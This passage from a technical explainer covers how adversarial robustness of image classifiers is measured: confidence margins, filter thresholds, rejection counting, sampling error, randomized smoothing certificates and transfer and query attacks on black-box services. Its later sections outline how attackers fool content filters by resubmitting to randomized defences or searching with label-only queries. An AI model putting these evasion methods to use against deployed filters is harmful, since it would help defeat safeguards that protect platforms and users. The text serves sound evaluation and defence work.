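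The averages in the same paper are better evidence. On handwritten digits, the attack fooled a simple linear classifier on 99.9% of images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in the wrong answers. It fooled a deeper network less often, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training removed most of the deeper network's errors, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%. The error rate and the confidence of the errors are separate results, and readers can't infer one from the other.

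### Just over the boundary or far beyond it

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the evaluator choose how far an image goes past the decision boundary, the line where two classes have equal scores. For a target class t, it looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

(squared ℓ2 length of the change) + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

The constant c balances the two parts. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit. Further change would only add length, so the attack ends with an image that barely crosses the boundary. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than the largest other logit, which makes its softmax score e^5 (about 148) times the next-highest score.

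Because κ is measured in logits, its significance depends on the scale of a network's logits. A margin of 5 is large on an ordinary network whose logits add up to 5.8, but negligible on a distilled network whose logits add up to 482.

Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results, which suits their aim of finding how small a change can be. Saving an image made with this setting rounds every colour value to a whole level, which can push the image back over the decision boundary, so they rounded the values first and repaired the image where necessary. The image would also fail against any system that acts only when the top class has a clear lead over the others.

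Adversarial examples made on one network are more likely to fool another when κ is higher, though the reported gain varies between studies. *TREND* (2020) found that examples with κ = 0 transferred poorly, and that κ = 30 improved transfer but required larger changes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, found that with higher κ, transfer improved only slightly and the attack succeeded less often on the network it was made for.

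The choice can also decide the outcome of a detection test. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), examples with κ = 0 got past a detector that compared an image's internal representation with those of normal images, but failed a simple check of the confidence score. The team then raised κ to 5 to pass the confidence check, and not one of the new examples got past the first detector. An evaluator with a single detector could have reported complete success or complete failure by picking κ. (The attack's failure against both checks together is weak evidence for the defence, since another loss might have found images that pass both.)

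Minimum-norm attacks such as FAB stop near the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget and usually pushes images further past the boundary. A report should therefore state the stopping rule and, ideally, the distribution of the altered images' scores. A reader can then work out the success rate at another threshold, at least for the same images.

### From a score to an action

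A filter with two classes, "banned" and "harmless", might block an image if p(banned) ≥ τ, where τ is the operating threshold. Choosing the class with the higher score is the special case τ = 0.5. An operator who gets too many complaints about wrongly blocked images can raise τ. Some operators also send images with scores in a middle range to a human reviewer.

Suppose an evaluator alters each of 200 banned pictures to lower its score, then runs the filter on the originals, the altered versions and 10,000 permitted pictures. All numbers in this example are invented.

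| Threshold τ | Altered banned pictures let through | Original banned pictures let through | Honest pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |
| 0.8 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |

Both rows use the same altered files and the same network. The attack success rate rises from 30% to 75% because the operator raised the threshold to reduce false alarms. On a platform with a million legitimate uploads a day, the higher threshold prevents about 26,000 of them from being wrongly flagged. Each success rate describes the filter's robustness only at that row's threshold, so a headline figure of 30% would mislead an operator who runs the filter at 0.8.

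The success rate also depends on whether the denominator is all pictures or only those blocked before alteration. If every picture that got past the classifier unaltered also got past it after alteration, the attack overturned 50 of 190 blocked pictures at the lower threshold (26%) and 120 of 170 at the higher one (71%). With only 200 pictures, all these rates also have sampling error, which the next section covers.

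Stating τ alone is not enough, because the scale of the logits may change. If a software update doubles the logits of a two-class filter, a score of 0.67 becomes 0.80, and the filter can block images it previously passed at the same τ. The false positive rate on benign images avoids this problem. An evaluator who resets τ after the update so that the filter again blocks 0.4% of benign images restores the original decisions exactly. Outside researchers who see only a service's labels cannot do this and have to build their own decision rule, as the section on online filters describes.

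### Counting the images a classifier rejects

Some classifiers can abstain, usually by rejecting any image whose confidence score is below the operating threshold τ. Such a classifier may label an attacked image correctly, mislabel it, or reject it, and authors differ in how they count these outcomes.

Suppose a classifier accepts and correctly labels 100 images before an attack. For 25 of them, the attacker finds a version that the classifier accepts but mislabels. For another 35, the attacker can only cause a rejection, and the remaining 40 stay correct. Robust accuracy is 40% if rejections count as errors, 75% if they count as safe, and 62% (40 of 65) if the rejected images are left out.

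Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define a robust error for this case:

robust error at τ = (images with an accepted version that gets a wrong label) / (images with any accepted version)

"Version" includes the original image as well as every permitted modification of it. The classifier accepts the originals of the 35 images, so these images stay in the denominator and the result is 25%.

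Whether a rejection is safe depends on what follows it. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to take over. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service would count that as a success. The team proposes treating a rejection as an error when the change to the image is at most a chosen fraction α of the budget, and as safe when the change is larger. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, while at α = 0 the only rejections counted as errors are those of unaltered images. Plotting the result for all values of α lets operators use the value that reflects how harmful a rejection is in their system.

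### Why the false-alarm rate must be fixed

A classifier that rejects everything is never fooled, so a detection result means little without the share of honest images rejected. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have labelled correctly. They choose it on 1,000 images kept apart from the test, without looking at any attacked ones. (They call this a "99% true positive rate", since unaltered images are the positives in their terms. A "false positive" is then an adversarial example that gets through, the reverse of what many readers would expect.)

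Many papers on detection report the area under the ROC curve. For a confidence check, this is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random adversarial one. It averages over all thresholds, including useless ones. Suppose 5% of clean images score lower than every adversarial example and the other 95% score higher than all of them. The area is 0.95, but a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images catches no adversarial examples, because it lies within that lowest 5%.

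### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer with high confidence everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this is why its protection ends just outside, and trained for low confidence on attacked images instead. In their method, CCAT, the training target for an image with change δ mixes the correct label with an even spread over all K classes:

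target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − size of δ / ε)^10

The weight on the true label in the training target, λ, is 1 for an unaltered image. At half the budget it is 0.001, so the target is almost exactly 10% for each of ten classes. This training was intended to keep the network's scores low for larger changes and for changes measured in other norms, so that a threshold could reject those images too.

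An attack on such a network must produce a confident wrong answer, because the classifier rejects low-confidence ones. The team therefore rewrote its attacks to maximise the highest score of any wrong class, ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts, and kept the worst result for each image. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had a robust error of 52.2% against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 98.4% for an adversarially trained network that could also reject inputs. Both networks had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Against ℓ∞ attacks, CCAT did somewhat worse than the other network (68.4% compared with 62.7%), and doubling the allowed perturbation size raised its error to 92.4%. Even the original paper's results therefore show no useful protection against larger ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. The claim rested more on results from MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

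Chen and colleagues tested CCAT again with attacks that they describe as stronger.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Robust error, Stutz and colleagues | Robust error, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (used in training) | 7.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 11.9% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, about 8/255 (used in training) | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, about 16/255 | 53.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 (used in training) | 68.4% | 72.3% |
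| CIFAR-10, about 16/255 | 92.4% | 91.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues count the rejection of an unaltered image as an error and, on SVHN and CIFAR-10, allow a 5% rate of such rejections instead of 1%. These choices could explain the small difference on CIFAR-10 at the training budget, but not the 41-point difference on SVHN. In the original SVHN results, the best single run against CCAT reached an error of 23.6% and all runs together reached 39.1%, whereas one run against the adversarially trained network came within 4 points of the combined result. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to attack, but one would also expect such a gap if the search had not yet found all the errors.

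The new test covered only ℓ∞, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the claims about other norms. In the same year, *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) still described CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs and used it for comparison.

Chen and colleagues also found that CCAT rejects too readily. For 99.3% of the MNIST test images, the classifier rejected at least one version changed by at most 0.02, or 5 levels. This is unsurprising because, at a tenth of the perturbation budget, the training target gives the correct class a score of only 41%, below the threshold of about 60% on SVHN.

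One defence rejects an image if a short PGD attack on it changes the label. When the only rejections counted as errors were those of unaltered images, its error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 42.9%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold. The team that proposed the defence also designed the attacks behind both figures, so the 7-point gain needs independent testing.

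### Paired error rates in biometric tests

Makers of face and fingerprint readers have a standard for reporting both kinds of error. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, mask or other fake in front of the sensor. According to ISO (2023), it sets out how to assess and report detection of such attacks, and leaves out the countermeasures themselves. The usual measures, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains them, are

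APCER = attack presentations classified as genuine / all attack presentations

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

IAPMR = attack presentations that end in a match / all attack presentations, for the full system

If 6 of 200 masks pass the detector and 4 of those also match the person they imitate, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is 3% and the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR) is 2%. APCER corresponds to an attack success rate, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) corresponds to the false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER. The security "levels" that vendors often advertise come from a testing programme run by the laboratory iBeta, not from the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3.

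The 2023 edition added a mandatory combined figure, RIAPAR, which the vendor ID R&D describes as the rate at which the full system accepts attacks plus the rate at which it rejects genuine users. Reporting the sum makes it harder to advertise a low attack acceptance rate achieved by rejecting many genuine users. But a system that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 6% of genuine users has the same RIAPAR as one that accepts 6% and rejects 1%, so buyers still need both rates to distinguish these very different products.

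### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks also classify honest users' clean images less accurately than ordinary networks do. Bunzel's VanillaBench (July 2026) measures this loss for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tables. The last two columns give the average loss in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model on record and then against an ordinary model of the same architecture, where a published figure exists.

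| Data and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the comparison with the best model also reflects differences in size, design and training data. But Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources with different training methods, and the last column leaves out 94 models for which he found only a related architecture. One robust ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the ImageNet baselines use older training recipes, and a newer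 recipe might reverse that result.

An operator can weigh this loss against the expected number of attacks. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of clean images and 26.29% of images under attack, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5% of clean images. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of all images are attacks. If an error on an attacked image counts as 20 times as bad as an error on a clean one, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%.

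## Sampling error, repeated attempts and probabilistic guarantees

In the invented filter example, 60 of 200 altered pictures got through. Another 200 pictures of the same kind might have given 52 or 69, with no change to the filter or the attack. This variation is sampling error, and it depends mainly on how many pictures the evaluator tested.

### The margin around a measured rate

For a random sample of n images with a measured rate p,

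standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in roughly 95% of samples. Evaluators therefore often report p ± 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval, which is unrelated to a classifier's confidence score. At a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the margin is 8.6 points with 100 images, 2.7 points with 1,000 and 0.9 points with 10,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

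The study that tested the leaderboard's top network on a quarter of the images had a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain why its accuracies were half a point higher. That margin applies only to images sampled the same way as the test set, so it is of little use for estimating accuracy on an operator's own traffic, which may look nothing like CIFAR-10.

This simple interval behaves badly near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 images, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as though 50 pictures had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by collecting every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

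[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 50 successes out of 50, it runs from 92.9% to 100%.

### Fifty pictures on Baidu's service

In *DP-TRAE*, Du, Zhu and colleagues (2025) alter photographs so that recognition software misreads them but the owner can later restore the originals. They tested the method on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, targeting the top three categories it returned, and reported success on 46 of 50 images (92%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 81% to 97%). The attack works most of the time, but 50 images are too few to tell whether it fails on one picture in five or one in thirty.

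In the laboratory, the same method fooled the DenseNet-121 network on 99.0% of 1,000 images, with an interval from 98.2% to 99.5%. The two intervals don't overlap, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the lower rate on Baidu. The tests also differed in other ways, including Baidu's limit on the number of queries. Du and colleagues expect that more queries would raise the success rate.

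A confidence interval assumes a random sample. For the laboratory tests, the team drew 1,000 images at random from those the target models classified correctly. For the Baidu test, they write only that they "selected" 50 images. Nothing suggests that they chose easy ones, but if an evaluator chooses easy images or drops those on which a trial run failed, no formula can correct the resulting bias. The interval from 81% to 97% is therefore valid only if the 50 images were effectively a random sample.

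### What zero successes in 50 trials permits

Suppose an attack fails on all 50 test images. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. This drops to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the test is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3/n. (The two-sided Wilson interval is a little wider and reaches 7.1%.)

If 5.8% of altered pictures evade the classifier, a service that receives 100,000 of them a day would let 5,800 through. To support a claim that the true rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 trials with no successful evasions.

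### Two models on the same pictures

The top two rows of RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table have best known accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%. The 0.61-point lead is a net difference of 61 images out of 10,000. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error for their difference would be 1.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

But both scores come from the same 10,000 pictures, and a picture that both networks get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better. Let b be the number of pictures that only the leader classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the runner-up does. If the networks were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the lead with the spread that such tosses would produce:

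z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. The table shows three invented examples with the same lead of 61 images.

| Only the leader correct | Only the runner-up correct | Disagreements | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 70 | 201 | 4.3 |
| 331 | 270 | 601 | 2.5 |
| 1,031 | 970 | 2,001 | 1.4 |

The lead is hard to explain by chance if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 970 pictures. Readers can't run a paired test because the leaderboard lists only totals. The runner-up is the leader's network with the MeanSparse operation added, so the two probably agree on most pictures, and the lead may well be more than chance. Anyone could check this if evaluators published the result for each picture. The attack alters each picture differently for each network, but pairing requires only that the originals are the same.

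### Errors that the interval does not cover

Such statistics don't account for every source of error, as the runner-up's corrected score shows. Its original 75.28% under AutoAttack has a 95% interval from 74.4% to 76.1%, well above the corrected 73.10%. Before the correction, this network led the other by 157 images, which would have been significant even under the cautious test for separate samples (z = 2.5).

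The interval was calculated correctly, but it describes how much the score would vary with other pictures under the same attack, and a stronger attack changes the quantity being measured. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the error from missed adversarial examples, so with a weak attack it just gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, partly to keep new defences from being tailored too closely to AutoAttack.

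Random choices in the attack and in training also make results vary. Changing an attack's seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) has the same effect as a restart, so the worst result for each image is again what counts. Reporting the run with the highest accuracy overstates the defence's robustness. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two networks trained by the same recipe usually differ in robust accuracy.

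An interval based on test images treats the network as fixed, so it supports a claim only about that network. To claim that one training method is better than another, a team has to train several networks with each. Suppose five networks trained with one method score 49.6%, 50.2%, 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.4%. Their mean is 50.6%, with a standard error of 0.32 points. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 0.9 points. If a single network trained with a second method scores 51.3%, its lead of 0.7 points over the mean is weak evidence that the second method is better, because the score is within the range of the first five.

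### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again, and the calculation is the same as for random restarts. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A filter that stops 98% of attempts can therefore let through most attackers who try 100 times.

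The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, and a measured average of 2% doesn't guarantee either. The table shows three cases with the same single-attempt success rate but very different results over 100 attempts on the same image.

| What the 2% average consists of | Pictures that succeed within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every picture has a 2% chance on each try | 87% |
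| Half the pictures have a 4% chance, the rest none | 49% |
| 2% of the pictures always succeed, the rest never | 2% |

The last row describes a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same file. Resubmitting an unchanged picture gains nothing, so the attacker has to alter it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a classifier with random steps is more exposed. If it classifies a picture correctly with probability p on each query, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which is only 37% for p = 99% and N = 100. They call this the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until they get it. The attacker needs no skill, only the returned label and permission to resubmit.

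Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. They compared drawing fresh noise for every query with always reusing the same noise. For every number of copies they tried, including the 100 used in the original work, accuracy with fresh noise fell as the attacker repeated the query, while accuracy with fixed noise stayed level. The drawback of fixed noise is that a picture that fools the classifier once will fool it every time.

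Randomness also complicates evaluation. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator before classification. In a white-box test with AutoAttack's version of PGD, its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness. The 21-point gain from full randomness is harder to interpret, because changing the noise can make the classifier harder to fool on one try or only make the attack's search harder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first testing the attack with the randomness held constant. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts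 to fall.

Real attackers may do better than the formula predicts because they learn from each failure and adjust the image. But the operator may restrict their attempts by limiting uploads or closing accounts.

The success rate an operator needs depends on the decision. To estimate how many of 10,000 unrelated single attempts will get through, the operator can use the single-try rate, so a rate of 2% predicts about 200 successes. To judge whether a determined person can post one particular picture, the operator needs the share of pictures that succeed within the permitted number of tries. If five tries are permitted and each independently has a 2% chance of success, that share is 9.6%. It is safer to measure this share directly than to calculate it from the single-try rate, by giving the test attack five tries per picture and reporting the fraction of pictures that succeed.

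### Randomized smoothing

All the robust accuracies above depend on how well an attack searched for adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing instead provides a certificate, by turning an ordinary classifier into a new one whose answers provably resist small ℓ2 changes to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a radius the method can guarantee without more information about the underlying network.

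The method makes many copies of a picture and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The ordinary network labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. To certify that answer, the evaluator uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then labels 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often that class appears. Using fresh copies prevents a chance result in the first sample from inflating the estimate.

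The count gives only an estimate of the leading class's true probability, so the evaluator calculates a lower bound p on it. Cohen and colleagues chose the bound so that it is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise the answer is certified for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

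The formula works because altering a picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the network that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat boundary between the two classes, perpendicular to δ. For that network, the leading class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network with the same p loses no more votes than this one, so the guarantee holds for any network and any attack within the radius.

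Suppose σ is 0.25 and the leading class gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, or 99%. The lower bound on its true share is then about 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 2.29, the radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57, slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, moves each value by about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale. If the lower bound were 60%, the radius would be only 0.06.

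The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. With 100 copies, the radius could not exceed 1.5σ. A sudden drop to zero in a certified accuracy curve may therefore be caused by the number of copies rather than a weakness of the classifier.

The 0.1% failure probability applies to each certificate, so up to about 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. This error comes from the random draw of noise samples and is separate from the sampling error in the choice of test pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 pictures at a radius of 0.5. With only 500 pictures, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, far larger than any effect of the 0.1% failure probability.

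A deployed system also differs slightly from the classifier in the proof, which in effect takes infinitely many votes. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the team's hardware, while answering with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, compared with 1% at 10,000 copies. An attacker inside the certified radius can't change which class wins the ideal vote, but can narrow the margin so much that the real system often abstains. Whether an abstention counts as a successful attack depends, as with any rejection, on what happens next.

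More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. In the ImageNet tests, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. One remedy is to clean the noisy copies with an image generator before the network labels them. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the cleaned copies moved further from the originals as the noise grew. They therefore trained the network on the noise patterns that confused it most, and reported higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

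### Certified and attack-based accuracy in the same norm

Another kind of certificate has no failure probability. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output cannot change by more than the ℓ2 length of the change to the image. If such a network has two classes and the sign of its output decides the label, an output of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3 without sampling noisy copies of the image.

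The table compares their best CIFAR-10 network with the top entries in RobustBench's ℓ2 table from about the end of 2020. All these networks used the standard training images, and those marked "extra data" also used additional data.

| Network | Evidence | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, extra data | Proof | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, extra data | Proof | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
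| LipNeXt, extra data | Proof | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| RobustBench leader, extra data | AutoAttack | 0.50 | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| RobustBench leader, no extra data | AutoAttack | 0.50 | 90.90% | 74.50% |

Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is at most 55.8%, at least 24 points below what the 2020 leader kept under attack. The attack may have missed adversarial examples on the 2020 network, and the design that makes a proof possible may make LipNeXt less robust. The table can't separate these two effects. A proof and an attack give lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy only if both concern the same network.

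Noise-based certificates still look stronger at large radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues certify 22.4% of images, more than earlier networks of the same kind. Noise-based smoothing certified 37% in 2019, though on only 500 images and with the 0.1% failure probability.

The norm matters as much for certificates as for attacks. In August, *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reported a certified accuracy of 79.78% at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network with smoothing. This isn't comparable with the main leaderboard's 73.71% at 8/255, because the certificate is in ℓ2 and the leaderboard uses ℓ∞. In ℓ2, 8/255 is a length of 0.03, a sixteenth of the customary budget of 0.5. It allows a change of 8 levels to one colour value, or of 0.14 levels to all of them. The network's mean certified radius is 1.18, so many of its certificates must extend well beyond 8/255, but the mean doesn't show how many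 pictures remain certified at 0.5. To cover every change that the main leaderboard allows, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in the LipNeXt rows.

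## From a laboratory model to a system that can only be queried

The attacker in the leaderboard tests knows every weight of the network, but someone who wants to fool a cloud service usually has only an upload form or a programming interface that returns labels and sometimes scores. That leaves two approaches. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate model they control to work out how to alter the image, then submits the result to the target. In a query attack, they submit many altered versions of the image to the target and use its outputs to choose the next one.

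### Why transfer works

The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar pictures come to rely on similar features, so a change that removes the features one network uses to recognise a panda also removes some of those another uses. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) that two networks trained well on the same data represent it in much the same way even though their weights differ. They state this as a lemma without a formal proof, but it fits the observation that attacks transfer best between similar designs.

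Gradients make the idea more precise. Suppose the attacker moves each of the n colour values by ε, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Suppose also that the entries of the target's gradient all have the same size m, and that a share a of them have the same sign as the surrogate's. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by about

ε · m · n · (2a − 1)

With full agreement (a = 1), the loss rises by the white-box amount, ε·m·n. With a = 0.5, the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it cancel out. At a = 0.55, the loss rises by 10% of the white-box amount. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, random noise of the same size as the attack's change typically changes the loss by 0.26% of the white-box amount, so the attack at a = 0.55 is about 39 times as effective as noise.

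A longer search on the surrogate can make transfer worse, because it also exploits quirks that other networks don't share. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the success rates of four attacks. ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of network from ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

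| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The plain ten-step attack beats the single-step attack by 50 points on the surrogate but does worse than it on the other networks. In a white-box evaluation, a single-step attack beating a ten-step one would be a sign of a faulty attack, but in a transfer test it is normal. Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step, and GRA averages the gradients of many nearby pictures. Both make the search depend less on the surrogate's gradient at any single point. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and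 colleagues, 2025) compares the surrogate to training data and the target to test data, since an altered picture can overfit to the surrogate just as a network can overfit to its training pictures.

The success rates in the last column probably depend more on the network's clean accuracy than on the attacks. Three of the four attacks succeed about 40% of the time on the adversarially trained network, which is more often than the plain ten-step attack succeeds on the undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered picture as a success. Robust ImageNet networks misclassify many unaltered pictures, so most of that 40% may be pictures the network would have misclassified without an attack.

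Average success rates can also be misleading when they include the surrogate. Niu and colleagues average each attack's success over nine networks, one of which is the surrogate. The targeted attack GI averages 11.0%, with 98.5% on the surrogate and less than 0.1% on the other eight networks. Another targeted attack, PGN, averages only 6.8%, but its 1.5% on the other eight networks is about 17 times GI's rate there. The average for the team's own method, GGS, drops from 17.7% to 8.5% when the surrogate is left out.

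Comparisons between attacks can also be wrong when the attacks are run under different settings. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks and nine defences on ImageNet. It recommends comparing each attack with others of its own type, under the same settings, and measuring how noticeable the changes to the image are. Under equal settings, an early method that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step outperformed its successors. Attacks with the same norm budget also differed widely in how noticeable they were, and those that transferred better tended to be easier to notice.

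### Surrogates that share the target's training data

In most evaluations of the 18 published attacks that Jalwana and colleagues list, the surrogate and the target shared training data and class labels. An attacker facing a commercial service normally has neither. To measure how much this matters, the team collected about 2 million pictures from sources such as Flickr and Google's search engine and trained surrogates on small sets of classes. They trained generators (networks that produce perturbations) against groups of these surrogates and tested the perturbations on ordinary ImageNet networks. In a second test, the surrogates were also ImageNet networks.

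| Surrogates used together | Accuracy drop, separate data and 24 classes | Accuracy drop, shared data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Shared data and classes increased the drop by 4 to 14 points, so laboratory tests with this overlap overstate what an outsider can do. But most of the drop remained without the overlap. The number of surrogates and classes mattered more, since a single surrogate with two classes produced a drop of only 20.5%.

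The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the number of classes also changed. The outsider in this experiment also had advantages that a real one may lack. The targets were a ResNet, a VGG and a MobileNet, all similar in design to the surrogates, and 15 of the 25 classes the team selected were ImageNet classes. The gap could be larger for a service with an unknown design and its own labels.

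### Learning from scores and from labels

If the target returns a score, the attacker can estimate a gradient without access to the weights. They raise one colour value by a small amount h, submit the picture again and calculate

slope for value i ≈ (new score − old score) / h

Estimating the full gradient for a 224 × 224 color image would take 150,529 queries, one for each color value in each pixel and one for the original image. Practical attacks therefore test a random sample of changes and keep those that help. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, works this way.

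*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) points out that commercial vision interfaces often return scores for the leading classes. If a service returns only a label, nearly every small change to the picture leaves that label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Decision-based attacks get around this by starting from a picture that already gets the wrong label and moving it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query can halve the interval that contains the decision boundary, so if the two pictures are 64 small steps apart, six queries find the step at which the label changes.

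When an attacker sees only labels, a search in one direction finds one point on the decision boundary, and the attacker has to repeat the search in other directions to find a point closer to the original image. Hiding the scores therefore generally increases the number of queries an attack needs, but does not prevent it.

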